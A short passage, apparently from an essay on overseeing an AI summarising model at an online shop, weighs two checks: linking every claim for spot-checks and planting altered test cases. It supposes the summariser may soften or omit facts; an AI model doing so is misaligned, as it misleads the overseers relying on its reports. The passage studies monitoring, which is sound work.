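Links and planted cases complement each other. The manager of the online shop could require a link for every claim in a summary and open a few each day to look for softening. A colleague could plant altered tests to find out what the summaries omit. At one planted case a week, planting 29 would take more than six months. If the shop switched to a new summarising model in that time, the earlier results would provide little evidence about the new one, and the colleague would have to start counting again.
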